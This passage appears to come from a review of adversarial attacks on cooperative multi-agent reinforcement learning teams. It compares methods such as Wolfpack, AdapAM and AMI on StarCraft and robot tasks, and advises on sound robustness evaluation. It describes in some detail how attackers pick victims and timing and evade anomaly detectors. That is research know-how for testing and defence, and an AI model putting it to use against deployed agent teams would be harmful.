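| so_many_baneling | 95.0% | 78.0% (11) | 53.6% (7) | 7.9% (5) |
| 3s_vs_4z | 90.8% | 66.2% (31) | 78.6% (16) | 58.3% (16) |

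On 1c3s5z, changing four actions by one of the nine agents was enough to make the team lose a battle of about 45 steps. Attacking at random steps had almost no effect. When the attacker made the victim take its lowest-valued action at a random 10% of steps, the team still won 94.7% of its battles.

On 3m and 8m, where all units are marines, learning when to attack was enough. On the last three maps in the table, also learning which action to choose made a large difference, so the lowest-valued action was a poor choice there even at well-chosen moments.

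The choice of victim mattered at least as much. The victim on 1c3s5z was the Colossus, the team's largest unit. When the attacker instead controlled two of the smaller units and changed a combined 100 to 115 or so actions per battle, the team still won 25% to 30% of the time. On 25m, which has 25 marines, the team won about 70% of the time with 30 to 45 attacks on a single marine, but only 16% to 19% with about 19 attacks spread over five marines.

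Hu and Zhang fixed the victims before training and left choosing them to future work. If their attacker had to perturb observations instead, a perturbation budget could rule out some of these few decisive actions, and an attack that depends on four actions would fail if it lost many of them.

### Attacking the agents that come to help

In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) first attack one agent and then, over the following steps, the agents most likely to help it. Like Hu and Zhang's attack, Wolfpack replaces the agents' actions and leaves their observations unchanged. Its results are therefore evidence about which agents to attack and when, but they don't show that small perturbations could do the same harm.

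One Wolfpack attack proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker picks one agent at random and replaces its action with the one that gives the lowest team value Qₜₒₜ.
2. It calculates how much this lowered Qₜₒₜ and works out how a training step based on that drop would change every other agent's Q-values.
3. It turns each agent's old and new Q-values into probabilities with a softmax and measures the KL divergence between them. The m agents with the largest divergence become the followers.
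4. Over the next three steps, it replaces each follower's action with the one that lowers Qₜₒₜ the most.

The training step in the second stage is hypothetical, because the team's weights are frozen. Real teammates instead respond to what they observe at the next step. A medic that already knows how to heal a wounded soldier needs no change to its Q-values, so this method may overlook the medic.

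To choose the moment, the attacker trains a transformer, a kind of neural network suited to sequences, to predict the coming states and observations. From these it estimates ΔQ, the total drop in Qₜₒₜ over the first attack and the three steps that follow, for each of the next 20 possible starting times. The probability of starting now is

P(start now) = e^(ΔQₜ/T) / ( e^(ΔQₜ/T) + … + e^(ΔQₜ₊₁₉/T) )

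where T is a temperature, set to 0.5. If all 20 starting times look equally good, the attack starts now with a probability of 5%. If starting now would lower the value by one unit more than any of the others, the probability is 28%.

Wolfpack thus plans its timing over several steps but still chooses its actions greedily. In the soldier example, it would make the soldier miss and then attack the medic, who has nobody to heal. The team would earn 7, more than it earns against the simple greedy attacker. Against a QMIX team, Wolfpack makes each victim take its own lowest-valued action and doesn't search for especially harmful combinations of actions.

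The table compares the win rates of ordinary QMIX teams under Wolfpack, random attacks, and EGA (evolutionary generation of attackers). EGA combines several learned attackers, each targeting one agent at a time.

| Map | No attack | Random | EGA | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 99.2% | 69.6% | 66.5% | 31.0% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 99.2% | 91.4% | 72.4% | 84.4% |
| 2s3z | 98.0% | 80.4% | 54.0% | 39.8% |
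| 8m | 97.6% | 69.0% | 71.2% | 11.4% |
| 1c3s5z | 99.1% | 94.8% | 83.0% | 59.2% |
| MMM | 99.2% | 66.4% | 70.6% | 10.4% |
| Average | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |

Wolfpack's lead is largest on 8m and MMM, where it has three and four followers respectively. On 8m, a single Wolfpack attack can change ten actions in four steps, while EGA changes one per step, so part of the lead may come from attacking more agents at once. The results also vary a lot between teams. On MMM, the standard deviation under Wolfpack is 14 points, and teams under Wolfpack won almost three times as often in the later experiments on the interaction-breaking attack as they did here.

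Tests of Wolfpack's separate parts are better evidence that the choice of agents and timing matters. On 8m and MMM, Lee and colleagues replaced the followers with the agents nearest to the first victim, or started the attack at random times while keeping the total number of attacks the same. Each change weakened the attack. Choosing the first victim by the lowest Qₜₒₜ instead of at random made the attack slightly stronger on MMM, but they kept the random choice because it produced more varied attacks for training.

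### Learning the victim and the action together

Neither of these attacks learns which agent to attack first. AdapAM, the black-box attack by Chen and colleagues discussed earlier, learns to choose both the victim and the action. One network takes the state as input and picks a victim, then a second uses the state and the chosen victim to pick the harmful action. On the map 27m_vs_30m, 27 agents have 36 actions each, so a single network would have to choose among 972 pairs, while the two networks choose among 27 victims and then 36 actions.

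The policy's reward is the negative of the team's, so it can learn to choose attacks that cause damage later. As with the director in PA-AD, this reward depends on what the victim does after seeing the perturbed observation.

AdapAM computes its gradients on copies of the victims, which it trains by generative adversarial imitation learning. One network learns to imitate an agent's choices while a second learns to tell the imitation from the original, and the two train against each other. The selection policy takes the full state as input at every step, which is more than many black-box attackers could observe.

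Chen and colleagues tested AdapAM on four StarCraft maps, two football scenarios and two particle tasks. The table shows the average rewards of QMIX teams attacked at every step. "Fixed victim" is the two-step attack by Lin and colleagues. AMCA, like RTCA, chooses its victims by differential evolution. The attack in the last column adds random perturbations to every agent's observation.

| Environment | No attack | Fixed victim | AMCA | AdapAM | Random, all agents |
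|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 1c3s5z | 20 | 13.68 | 10.34 | 9.02 | 9.36 |
| StarCraft, 8m | 20 | 14.56 | 12.36 | 9.57 | 11.08 |
| StarCraft, bane_vs_bane | 20 | 16.02 | 14.63 | 13.21 | 12.25 |
| StarCraft, 27m_vs_30m | 19.24 | 16.78 | 14.94 | 13.87 | 13.19 |
| Football, counterattack | 5.21 | 1.08 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Football, 3 against 1 | 5.43 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| Particles, spread | −547 | −968 | −1,018 | −1,059 | −1,057 |
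| Particles, reference | −9.7 | −35.1 | −36.6 | −38.8 | −37.7 |

AdapAM did more harm than the fixed-victim attack in all eight environments, with smaller perturbations. The methods also differ in how they choose actions and search for perturbations, so the improvement can't be attributed to the choice of victim alone.

The random perturbations did about as much harm as AdapAM, and more on the two maps with the largest teams. The comparison is uneven because the random attack perturbs every agent and its largest change to a feature was between 0.31 and 0.40, compared with 0.10 to 0.19 for AdapAM. Even so, it shows that AdapAM was well short of the worst case for an attacker with larger budgets and access to all agents.

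AdapAM was also harder to detect. Chen and colleagues ran a detector that predicts how each agent should act and flags unusual actions. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of attacks it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. On 27m_vs_30m, the score was 0.36 for AdapAM, 0.62 for the fixed-victim attack and 0.91 for the random perturbations. Switching victims may help because no single agent has to behave strangely for a whole battle.

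These results show more clearly which agents to attack than when to attack them. AdapAM always selects a victim and has no option to wait. Chen and colleagues also ran it at only a percentage of the steps in an episode, but they set that percentage themselves, whereas Hu and Zhang's attacker learns which moments are worth attacking.

### One agent that steers the others

An attacker may not need to reach most of the team. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) control one agent and train it to lead the others into mistakes. The other agents receive correct observations, and the controlled agent affects what they see only through its movements and other actions, so this attack, AMI, needs neither gradients nor access to the victims' networks.

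Rewarding the controlled agent only for the team's failure gives it little guidance on how to influence the others. A natural addition is a bonus for the mutual information between its action a and the next action b of a teammate:

I(a; b) = H(b) − H(b | a)

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and both terms are conditional on the state and the teammates' current actions. But the controlled agent can earn this bonus without influencing other agents. If it turns left whenever its neighbour is about to turn left anyway, a predicts b well and H(b | a) is small. In tests on one StarCraft map and one robot task, this bonus often made the attack weaker than no bonus, and a larger bonus weakened it further.

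Li and colleagues therefore drop the second term. The first term only rewards making the teammates less predictable, so they replace it with a bonus for bringing each teammate's predicted next action close to a target action. A second learner, the targeted adversarial oracle, chooses these targets. It sees the full state and learns from the same reward as the attacker, so it can find targets that do harm later in the episode. The oracle is used only in training, and once deployed, the controlled agent acts on its own observations.

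The teams were trained with MAPPO, and the attacker always controlled the first agent. Across six StarCraft tasks and six simulated-robot tasks, AMI did the most harm in 10. The four competing attacks controlled the same agent, so they could also deprive the team of its help. AMI's lead suggests that steering the other agents adds harm beyond the loss of that help.

On 10m_vs_11m, the attack split the marines into two groups that reached the enemy at different times. The oracle's targets had sent some marines north while others went straight east. The first group died before the second could help, and the survivors fired at different enemies instead of killing one at a time. The controlled marine also walked up to the enemy and died. That loss alone may explain much of the attack's effect, since one idle marine was enough to make ordinary QMIX teams lose most of their battles on 8m.

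A test with ten small wheeled robots separates the two effects more clearly. The robots had to gather in one place, and the attacker tried to keep them apart. Under the competing attacks, the controlled robot drove away and the other nine gathered as usual. Under AMI, one of the nine followed the controlled robot and stayed with it. Li and colleagues ran each attack ten times on the real robots, and AMI's advantage over every competitor was statistically significant. Harm can therefore spread to an agent that nobody has perturbed. But here it reached only one of nine, far from the "collectively worst-case" outcome that Li and colleagues claim for the attack in simulation.

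An attacker who perturbs observations could use the same approach by making one victim behave like AMI's controlled agent, if the perturbation budget is large enough to induce those actions. An attack that looks only one step ahead, such as c-MBA, would not choose actions for their influence on the other agents, because the gradient of the next state does not include information about how those agents will respond.

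## What a weak attack says about a team's robustness

On the StarCraft map 3m, an ordinary QMIX team kept most of its reward when Guo and colleagues attacked it with ATLA, a learned attack. The same team lost every battle when PA-AD attacked it with the same budget, so someone who had run only ATLA might have wrongly called the team robust.

The return under any permitted attack is only an upper bound on the worst case W. A successful attack therefore proves, apart from sampling error, that the team is vulnerable, but after a failed attack W could still be anywhere below the measured return. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe the same asymmetry for image classifiers, where the attacker needs only one method that works while the defender has to show that none does.

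### What the inference assumes

The step from "the gradient attack failed" to "the team is robust" needs three assumptions:

- The search raised the attack's loss about as far as the budget allows.
- The perturbations with the highest loss are also the ones that lower the team return the most.
- Attacking other agents, or at other times, wouldn't do much more harm.

If all three hold, the measured return is close to W. But each has failed in earlier experiments. On 3m, ATLA used the right objective, but its training found a poor attack. On the simulated robot Walker2d, Maximal Action Difference (MAD) failed, while an attack with a better loss did great harm. On 1c3s5z, attacking the Colossus did far more harm than attacking two smaller units.

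A tester who records the loss as well as the return can often tell a poor search from a poor loss. Suppose FGSM reaches a loss of 1.2 and leaves the team with 12 points, while PGD leaves it with 14. If PGD reached a loss of 2.0, the search worked and the loss is a poor guide to harm. If it reached only 0.9, the search got stuck.

Showing that W is high requires a proof. One way is to prove that no permitted perturbation can change any agent's action in any situation, so the return can't fall. The Atari agent that Sun and colleagues failed to harm came close to this, since its action provably stayed the same in over 98% of cases. A team needs this guarantee for all its members at once. If it holds for each of five agents in 98% of steps, independently of the others, it holds for the whole team in only about 90% of steps.

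### How image classifiers passed weak tests

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers that the machine learning conference ICLR accepted in 2018. All nine were claimed to be robust against white-box attackers, but without proofs. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the attacker had no useful gradient to follow even though harmful perturbations still existed.

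They did this in three ways, and Athalye and colleagues found a remedy for each:

- Some defences process the image with a step that has no usable derivative. The attacker runs this step as usual, but replaces it with a similar differentiable function when computing the gradient.
- Others make random choices, so a single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
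- Others pass the image through such a long computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The attacker searches over a different variable, from which the image can be computed without this problem.

With these changes, the attacks broke six of the seven defences completely, cutting their accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and one partly, cutting its accuracy to 55%. The attacks stayed within the limits set in each defence's own paper. Training on PGD examples, the method of Mądry and colleagues, didn't rely on obfuscated gradients and kept an accuracy of 47%.

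Much like the first remedy, the softmax in attacks on QMIX agents lets the gradient reflect how the observation affects the action, but not how the action affects the team return.

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports that training classifiers by reinforcement learning, instead of on labelled examples in the usual way, raised accuracy under PGD from about 5% to 56% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Under a stronger version of PGD from AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, accuracy was 15.4% with ordinary training and 16.7% with reinforcement learning. The ordinary classifier scored higher under the stronger attack than under the weaker one, so the two tests probably differed in more than the attack, but reinforcement learning's large lead nearly disappeared. When both kinds of training also included adversarial examples, reinforcement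 learning kept a clear lead, with 36.3% against 21.8%. Agents in a team also learn by reinforcement learning, so their gradients may be hard to follow for similar reasons, although results from image classifiers alone cannot establish this.

### Warning signs in the results on teams

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a gradient attack has failed to find existing weaknesses. Four of them have close parallels in the experiments on teams:

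| Warning sign | Similar result for a team |
|---|---|
| One gradient step does more harm than many | On 3s5z with two QMIX victims, FGSM left a reward of 13.8 and PGD left 15.0 |
| A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack | Misalign came very close to an untargeted white-box attack on 10m_vs_11m |
| Random changes work where the gradient fails | Random noise on the states did more harm than SAJA's PGD search in all twelve comparisons |
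| A larger budget doesn't help | MinMax raised the safety cost less at some larger budgets |

The fifth sign is an attack that sometimes fails even with an unlimited perturbation. This is suspicious for a classifier, because an attacker who can replace the whole image should always be able to cause an error. For a team, nobody knows in advance how low the return could go. Letting the attacker control the victims' actions directly gives a rough estimate, since an optimal attacker with that control can do at least as much harm as one who can only change their observations.

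With a classifier, the signs suggest that the gradient is misleading, but with a team, the problem may be the loss itself.

The absence of warning signs doesn't prove much either. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it had become common to treat the five signs as a sufficient test. They argue that the signs don't cover every case of obfuscated gradients, so a defence can pass the checklist and still appear robust because its gradients are obfuscated.

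### The case for testing with cheap attacks

W may be too pessimistic in practice. It assumes an attacker who knows every agent's network and memory, sees the full state and finds the best possible plan. Real attackers may have far less. PA-AD needs the victims' networks and millions of training steps, and AdapAM needs the full state at every step. If an attacker can copy one agent's network but has no simulator to train in, FGSM is one of the few attacks available, so a team that withstands it has some protection. Resistance to random noise is also useful in itself, because sensors can fail without any attacker.

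This is a good reason to state what kind of attacker is assumed. Athalye and colleagues also tested each defence within the limits its designers had chosen, because breaking it by exceeding those limits would prove little. A team can be robust against attackers with limited means even if its W is very low.

But the tester must then look for the best attack that such an attacker could mount, and this is rarely plain FGSM. Someone without the weights can still run Misalign, and someone with the weights and a simulator can train a director for PA-AD. The attacker only has to do this training once, even if the same team operates in a hundred places. Resistance to an attack that takes little computation therefore matters most where it is hard to obtain the weights or a simulator, and much less where both are public.

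### The same teams under three kinds of attack

MARLSafe, the testing framework from *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, shows how much the verdict can depend on the attack. It tests QMIX and MAPPO teams in three ways:

- The state test perturbs observations with FGSM and a budget of 0.05, after training.
- The reward test corrupts training. In each episode, it reverses the sign of the highest 10% of rewards.
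- The action test turns one agent into a "traitor", which learns to make the team lose while its teammates' policies stay fixed. The traitor sees only its own observations.

The table gives the percentage of 32 battles that each team won, with the average reward in brackets. On 11m, eleven marines fight eleven others.

| Map and team | No attack | State test | Reward test | Action test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
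| 2s3z, QMIX | 96.9 (19.7) | 9.4 (11.9) | 0 (5.3) | 0 (10.1) |
| 2s3z, MAPPO | 100 (20.0) | 65.6 (17.9) | 0 (0.0) | 0 (11.6) |
| 11m, QMIX | 100 (20.0) | 0 (9.8) | 0 (0.0) | 6.3 (9.9) |
| 11m, MAPPO | 100 (20.0) | 31.3 (14.6) | 0 (5.9) | 0 (10.5) |

According to the paper's text, all win rates in the state test are below 15%, but the table shows that this is true only of QMIX. The MAPPO team on 2s3z would seem fairly robust if tested with FGSM alone, yet a single traitor made it lose every battle. The paper also suggests that QMIX withstands the traitor better on 11m, but its 6.3% win rate there is two wins in 32 battles.

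MAPPO's better results in the state test could mean that its agents are more robust, or only that this form of FGSM works poorly against them. The attack lowers the network's score for the preferred action and ignores the scores of the others. If all the scores fall together, as Lin and colleagues observed for the values of a QMIX agent, the agent still chooses the same action. The paper suggests that the centralised network used in training may explain the difference, but doesn't test this.

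Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in single agents. Policies trained with TRPO and A3C, which learn action probabilities as MAPPO does, seemed more resistant to FGSM than policies trained with DQN, which learns action values as QMIX does. Neither comparison shows whether the worst case is also less severe for agents that learn action probabilities. Testing that would require a strong attack adapted to each kind of agent.

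### When FGSM disrupts learning

FGSM can also do harm during training. Fujimoto and Pedersen (2021) tested it on a two-player trading game in *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI*, a working paper marked as a preliminary draft. Each player receives one of 12 items and sends one of 12 signals to the other player. Both then privately request a trade. They earn 1 if each asks to exchange its own item for the other's, and nothing otherwise.

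The players learn with a method that represents what everyone can infer about the hidden items as a list of probabilities. Fujimoto and Pedersen perturbed this list with FGSM during training, using budgets of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and trained each group five times. After 1,000 episodes, the unperturbed group had an expected return above 0.99 in nearly every run. The perturbed groups reached this level significantly less often, and larger budgets lowered the average return further.

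These budgets are very large. Before any signal, each of the 12 items has a probability of 1/12, or about 0.08, so even a budget of 0.3 can overwhelm the information in the list. Fujimoto and Pedersen report no comparison with random changes of the same size, which might have slowed learning just as much.

The trading-game result also measures something different from MARLSafe's state test. In MARLSafe, the agents had finished learning, so FGSM could change only what they did next. In the trading game, each perturbation could also affect what the players learned, and the effects of many small errors could persist in the policy. A team that learns badly under FGSM may still withstand the same attack once deployed if it trains undisturbed, and the reverse is also possible.

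### Does robustness carry over from one disturbance to another?

In their 2025 study of robustness and resilience, Li and colleagues tested far more combinations of teams and disturbances. The teams controlled pairs of robot hands, swarms of small drones, traffic and the voltage in power grids, all in simulators, some of which were built on real data. The study covers 18 tasks, 34 variants of the training settings, 5 random seeds and 27 test conditions, for a total of 82,620 experiments and about 230,000 GPU hours.

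One of the 27 conditions has no disturbance. The other 26 test each of 13 disturbances in two ways. In the robustness tests, the disturbance continues throughout the episode. In the resilience tests, the team starts in the state the disturbance left behind and has to recover without further interference.

Six of the disturbances Li and colleagues used affected observations. These were Gaussian noise, a greedy attack (MAD) and a learned attack (built on ATLA and PA-AD), each applied to all agents or, with a larger budget, to a single agent. Six similar disturbances replaced actions, and one varied physical properties of the environment, such as mass and speed.

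Li and colleagues then calculated how closely results under different disturbances were correlated. The correlations were significantly lower between different kinds of disturbance than within the same kind, and significantly lower between attacks on one agent and attacks on all agents than within either group. They conclude that robustness doesn't generalise and call these disturbances "uncorrelated", but their tests show only lower correlations, which may still be well above zero.

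The evidence on one agent versus all is also weaker than it looks. For robustness, the reported p-value is just below 0.05. The statistics imply that the test used 144 correlations, but twelve disturbances form only 66 different pairs. A full 12 by 12 table would give 144, but it counts every pair twice and includes each disturbance's perfect correlation with itself. If the test used that table, the reported p-value is too low.

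A team's return under a weak attack can be a poor estimate of its worst case even if it correlates perfectly with its return under a stronger attack. Suppose three teams earn 18, 16 and 14 under a greedy attack, and 6, 4 and 2 under a learned one. The correlation is 1, so the greedy attack ranks the teams correctly, but it overstates each team's return under the learned attack by 12 points.

The study gives some support for using tests that need little compute. Under mild disturbances, teams that cooperated well without interference also tended to be robust. This link weakened steadily as the disturbances did more damage, so good performance without interference is weak evidence of robustness to a strong attack.

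MAPPO and a related method, HAPPO, withstood disturbed observations better than MADDPG, while MADDPG withstood disturbed actions better. Li and colleagues attribute MAPPO's advantage to its centralised critic, but MADDPG has one too, so the critic can't be the whole explanation.

Choosing the best training settings for each task raised robustness by an average of 35%. One recommended practice, called early stopping, keeps the version of the team with the best combined score for cooperation, robustness and resilience. This favours versions on which the chosen attacks happened to fail, so part of the gain may disappear under a new attack. This concern applies less to another recommendation, the Leaky ReLU activation function. It passes on a small gradient where the standard function passes on none, which should make gradient attacks easier, yet the teams that used it were more robust.

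Two papers disagree about what one defence can resist, which shows how much a finding of robustness depends on the attacks used in the test. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) train agents to infer from experience which teammate an attacker may have taken over, and report that this defence also resists attacks on observations. The 2025 study, which shares several authors with the 2023 paper, cites the same defence as an example of a method that resists changed actions but remains vulnerable to changed observations.

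### What training on a weak attack buys

A weak attack can still be useful in training. Guo and colleagues trained QMIX teams in four ways and then tested each team against three attacks. One team trained on observations perturbed by FGSM. Two others trained in alternation with an attacker, either ATLA or PA-AD. The fourth used policy regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

max( max Q(õ, a) − Q(õ, a*), −10 ), summed over the agents

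Here a* is the action an agent prefers on its true observation, õ is the perturbed observation, and the inner maximum runs over all other actions a. The penalty keeps falling until the preferred action leads every other action by 10.

As before, the attack targeted every agent at every step. Each cell below gives the percentage of battles won on 2m_vs_1z, 3m, 3s_vs_3z and 2s3z, in that order.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | ATLA | PA-AD |
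|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100, 98, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0, 5 | 0, 81, 74, 90 | 0, 0, 0, 2 |
| FGSM | 87, 92, 100, 100 | 100, 97, 100, 100 | 100, 97, 100, 100 | 85, 77, 84, 94 |
| Policy regularisation | 100, 34, 100, 98 | 94, 97, 100, 95 | 98, 94, 100, 98 | 77, 82, 82, 95 |
| ATLA | 53, 90, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 100, 2, 100, 100 | 0, 2, 0, 13 |
| PA-AD | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100, 97, 98, 95 | 100, 90, 100, 100 | 98, 97, 90, 97 |

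Training on FGSM made the teams much more robust to PA-AD. They won 85% of their battles on average under that attack, while the ordinary teams won almost none. This result is more encouraging than Guo and colleagues' conclusion that FGSM training doesn't make QMIX robust enough against stronger attacks. The teams trained on PA-AD did better still, winning 95.5% on average.

Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the robustness of the teams trained against it, because they won 99% of their battles under that attack. Their 85% win rate under PA-AD may also be too high. PA-AD's director has to learn how a particular team reacts, so one trained against a different team might miss this team's weaknesses.

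The teams trained against ATLA show much more clearly that resisting one attack does not make a team robust. On three maps they won every battle under ATLA but at most 3% under FGSM, an attack that needs no training. ATLA's weakness explains only part of this, because on 2m_vs_1z it made the ordinary team lose every battle. The team trained against it there apparently learned to resist only the perturbations that ATLA happened to produce. FGSM computes its perturbations from the current network, so they change with the team during training.

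Defensive training can also damage normal play. On 3m, the team trained with policy regularisation won 97% of its battles under FGSM but 34% without an attack. An attacker can leave the observations unchanged, so the return without an attack is also an upper bound on W. For this team it is the lowest bound in the table, with a reward of 11.6 compared with 17.8 under PA-AD. The required lead of 10 may contribute to the damage. If an agent's values are on the same scale as the team's maximum reward of 20, the penalty forces a large gap between actions that may be equally good.

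Small perturbations are not always the best ones to train on, either. Lee and colleagues trained teams with the interaction-breaking attack and compared three ways of disturbing the same selected features of the observations. Erasing the features produced more robust teams than applying FGSM or Gaussian noise. They tested the teams in a battle with one unit disabled, so in this case the robustness gained from training on disturbed observations did carry over to the loss of a teammate.

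### What a sound evaluation reports

An evaluation needs the team's results without an attack, including how they vary with the starting position. Otherwise, a tester may blame the attack for battles that the team would have lost anyway. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) point out in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that teams can fail to coordinate even when nobody interferes. They count an episode as a failure if its reward falls below a threshold, such as two standard deviations below the team's own average. Their method first picks out starting positions where the agents' value estimates disagree, and in most of their tests it exposed more failures than choosing positions at random or with a genetic algorithm.

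Random perturbations should target the same agents at the same timesteps as the gradient attack, with the same budget. Randomly moving each feature up or down by the full budget makes a fairer comparison than Gaussian noise, which may mostly be much smaller than the budget allows. If random perturbations do as much harm as the gradient attack, the attack has probably missed more harmful perturbations.

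The gradient attacks should use several losses, including one that only tries to change the action, one that follows a value estimate, and one that aims at a chosen harmful action. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the team won far less often under FGSM aimed at a chosen harmful action than under plain FGSM. The report should give the value the search reached for each loss.

At least one attacker should learn from the team return while training against the team under test. The number of training runs and settings matters, because most runs may produce weak attackers. The attack with the lowest result should then be tested again on new episodes, because that result may be low partly by chance. If ten attacks are equally strong and each average has a standard error of 0.5 points, the lowest average will typically be about 0.8 points too low.

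The report should cover attacks on one agent, on several and on all of them, as well as attacks that can switch victims. Li and colleagues recommend testing both individual and group disturbances, which is sound advice even if their correlations are less certain than they suggest. When an attack has one victim, the evaluation should try each agent in turn, because an average can hide an agent like the Colossus.

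When an attack fails, the share of actions it changed helps explain why. If 95% of the attacked actions changed and the team return stayed the same, the perturbations worked but caused harmless errors, and an attacker with better targets might still defeat the team. If hardly any actions changed, either the search failed or the perturbation budget is too small, and the tester should try a stronger search before concluding that the team is robust.
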